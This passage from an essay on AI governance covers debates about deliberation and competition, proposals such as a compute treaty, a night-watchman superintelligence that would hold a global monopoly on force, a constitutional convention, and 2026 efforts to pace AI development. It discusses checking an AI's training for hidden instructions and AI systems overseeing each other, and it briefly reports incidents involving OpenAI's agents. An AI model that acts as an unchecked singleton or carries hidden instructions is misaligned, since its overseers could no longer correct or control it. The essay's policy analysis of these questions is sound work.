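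Christiano also worries that making everyone's resources secure would remove the competition that disciplines bad thinking. Alice might never ask what her resources are for, and Bob's community might reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions. Normally, people who cared more or saw the world more accurately would outcompete them. With secure resources, they could devote vast amounts to projects that nobody really likes. He suggests keeping some safer contests. For example, states might compete to be great places to live instead of fighting wars.

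Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these problems on the forum LessWrong, replied that this discipline may matter more than Christiano thinks. In his view, modern habits of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. People also hold beliefs partly to display their loyalty or intelligence, so without competition those habits might drift at random, like fashions in clothing. Dai guessed that more than half of the future's potential value would be lost through failures of deliberation.

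Christiano guessed that about 10% of the future's value would be lost through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competitive discipline would prevent perhaps half of the easier mistakes but few of the harder ones. On his figures, competition saves about 5% of the future's value, so decoupling is worthwhile if competition would destroy more than that. If competition could prevent half of a 50% loss, it would save 25%, and the case for decoupling would be much weaker.

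Neither had much evidence. Christiano saw little empirical support for permanent backsliding, and thought many of the scenarios where it happens depend on insecure property and threats of violence. Dai said direct evidence would be hard to find because nobody can see the far future, but he pointed to what he saw as severe backsliding in current public debate.

Their exchange also shows that decoupling would need considerable enforcement. Someone would have to protect property and prevent war while people deliberated. Among the easier mistakes, Christiano worried most about people locking in a poor view, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could help them make. He also expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space. Decoupling would therefore still need an enforcer, though one with less to do than under a general pause.

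### Limited authorities and how they might grow

The table compares three designs for an authority with a limited task.

| Design | Who decides | Who verifies | What expires | How it could become general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on one technology | Member states | Inspectors of laboratories and computer chips | The ban, once members agree that it is safe to proceed | More and more ordinary equipment comes under inspection |
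| Night-watchman AI | Major powers write its duties, and a panel or the AI settles unclear cases | The powers check its training, and then it watches everyone else | Nothing, unless the major powers agree to retire it | It interprets "peace" too broadly and nobody can resist |
| Convention on procedures | Delegates, then those who ratify their work | Courts and rival branches of government | Any clauses that the delegates give an end date | Delegates exceed their instructions, or the government they create expands |

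*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, partly modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would let people keep using today's safe applications but halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, so someone would have to judge when that condition was met.

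The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly reassuring. More than fifty years after it came into force, its inspectors still deal only with nuclear material. But it was initially set to last 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It also has gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four are widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The inspectors' powers may have stayed narrow partly because the world can live with some failures. If a single cheat could end a delay, the countries that agreed to it would be under more pressure to give inspectors whatever powers they asked for.

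A limit on computing power might also have to cover more and more machines over time. Suppose a treaty covers only computers that cost at least a billion dollars, and better programming halves the computing power that a dangerous system needs each year. After ten years, a machine costing about a million dollars would be enough, even if chips hadn't become any cheaper. The inspectors would then have to watch thousands of companies and universities.

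Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes a stronger authority, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI with far more than human ability. Its role between countries would resemble that of the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does little else. In Neyman's main scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war seems possible, and researchers have learned how to make AI trustworthy. The powers jointly build one system that prevents invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences, while national governments continue to deal with ordinary crime. If the system detected Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn that the invasion could not succeed.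 If Russia went ahead anyway, the system would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

The major powers would first agree on a written list of duties for the system, then monitor its training closely enough to be sure nobody had given it hidden instructions. Neyman isn't sure so much openness is realistic, and thinks the powers might have to accept a process they mostly but don't entirely trust. The system would keep improving itself so that it could safely permit others to build more capable AI.

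By Bostrom's definition this system would probably be a singleton, because no state could resist it and it would control the use of force everywhere. Only its instructions would limit it, and Neyman's list goes beyond what its name suggests, since the system would also prevent extortion in negotiations, entrenched dictatorship, and premature claims to space. He defends the rule on space by imagining that in 1700 England had given the other powers parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth, a bargain nobody today should feel bound by. That seems right, but a machine that looked for extortion in every negotiation would have to rule on most serious disputes between states.

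Neyman's readers objected that even the basic duty is vague. If China sent police officers to arrest people in Taiwan, or a state began to massacre a minority that then tried to secede, the machine would have to decide whether to intervene and against whom. One commenter pointed out that war is now the last resort in international bargaining, so if the machine banned war, much would depend on what replaced it. Existing property rights might work on Earth, but they don't cover unclaimed space, so the powers might have to settle some questions at the start that they had hoped to postpone.

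The commenters also disagreed about surveillance. One suggested that AI inspectors could search for self-replicating weapons and then have their memories erased, except for the official report, which isn't possible with human inspectors. Another replied that people would distrust the promise of erasure by default, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes once they had begun.

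Choosing an end date for such a system is hard. If its mandate ran out on a fixed day, states might arm themselves in advance. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers to amend or retire it, which gives each of them the kind of veto that Hanson worried about. A compromise would be to start winding the system down slowly unless, say, fourteen of twenty blocs voted to renew it, though this would protect people only if the system followed the vote. If each bloc independently had a 90% chance of favouring renewal, renewal would almost certainly pass; at 50%, it would pass only about 6% of the time.

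Neyman also suggests dividing the work among several systems, or having an American and a Chinese watchman oversee each other. That would reduce the danger from a single faulty machine, but the two watchmen might deadlock over the disputes that could start a war, such as Taiwan.

### Agreeing on procedures first

In an 80,000 Hours interview with William MacAskill, Wiblin (2026) suggested a comparison with founding a country. The founders may not know what its laws should be, but they may find it easier to agree on how to deliberate and vote. MacAskill called this a great analogy and gave the example of the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. The delegates locked in a system that left much more room for debate and later change than giving absolute power to one family would have.

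That convention is a less comforting precedent for anyone who wants a limited authority. Congress had called it only to revise the Articles of Confederation, a loose agreement among the states. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it, although the Articles required all thirteen to agree to any change. The federal government they created later grew far beyond its original size, and its spending rose from about 3% of national output in the late 1920s to more than 20% today.

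The delegates also fixed some outcomes. To win over southern states, they barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The delay worked as intended, since Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. But enslaved people had no say in the bargain and bore the harm of the twenty-year wait. A modern convention could likewise harm people or AI systems that have no delegates.

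A convention would also need time to meet. To provide it, the country with the most advanced AI could promise to pause its frontier work for one month once a panel of experts judged that progress had become explosive. It could then invite to the convention any country that verifiably paused as well. A leader more than a month ahead would keep its lead, so it might accept this more readily than a long moratorium. But the promise would be useless if progress were so fast that calling the meeting a few weeks late was too late.

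The coalition of democracies that Forethought suggested for building AGI would also need agreed procedures. If each of five members independently had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 0.03%. The chance of at least three becoming authoritarian would be about 6%, and three would be enough to win a majority vote. Wiblin suggested to MacAskill that such a project might have to get rid of its competitors to stay ahead, and could make a power grab easier. MacAskill called this a "huge tension" and the main worry about the idea.

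### The attempt to pace AI in 2026

Recent events show what AI companies will agree to without an enforcer. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

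OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month after incidents involving its own AI agents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). But a company that stops alone has to consider what its rivals will do. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stocker expected much the same competitive pressure to undo a long reflection.

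The American government declined to impose a common pace. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a few days earlier the United States had announced further talks with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two governments could use these to discuss a shared limit, but neither has agreed to one. By early October, companies had delayed only their own work, and no government had taken on the power to make other companies delay theirs.
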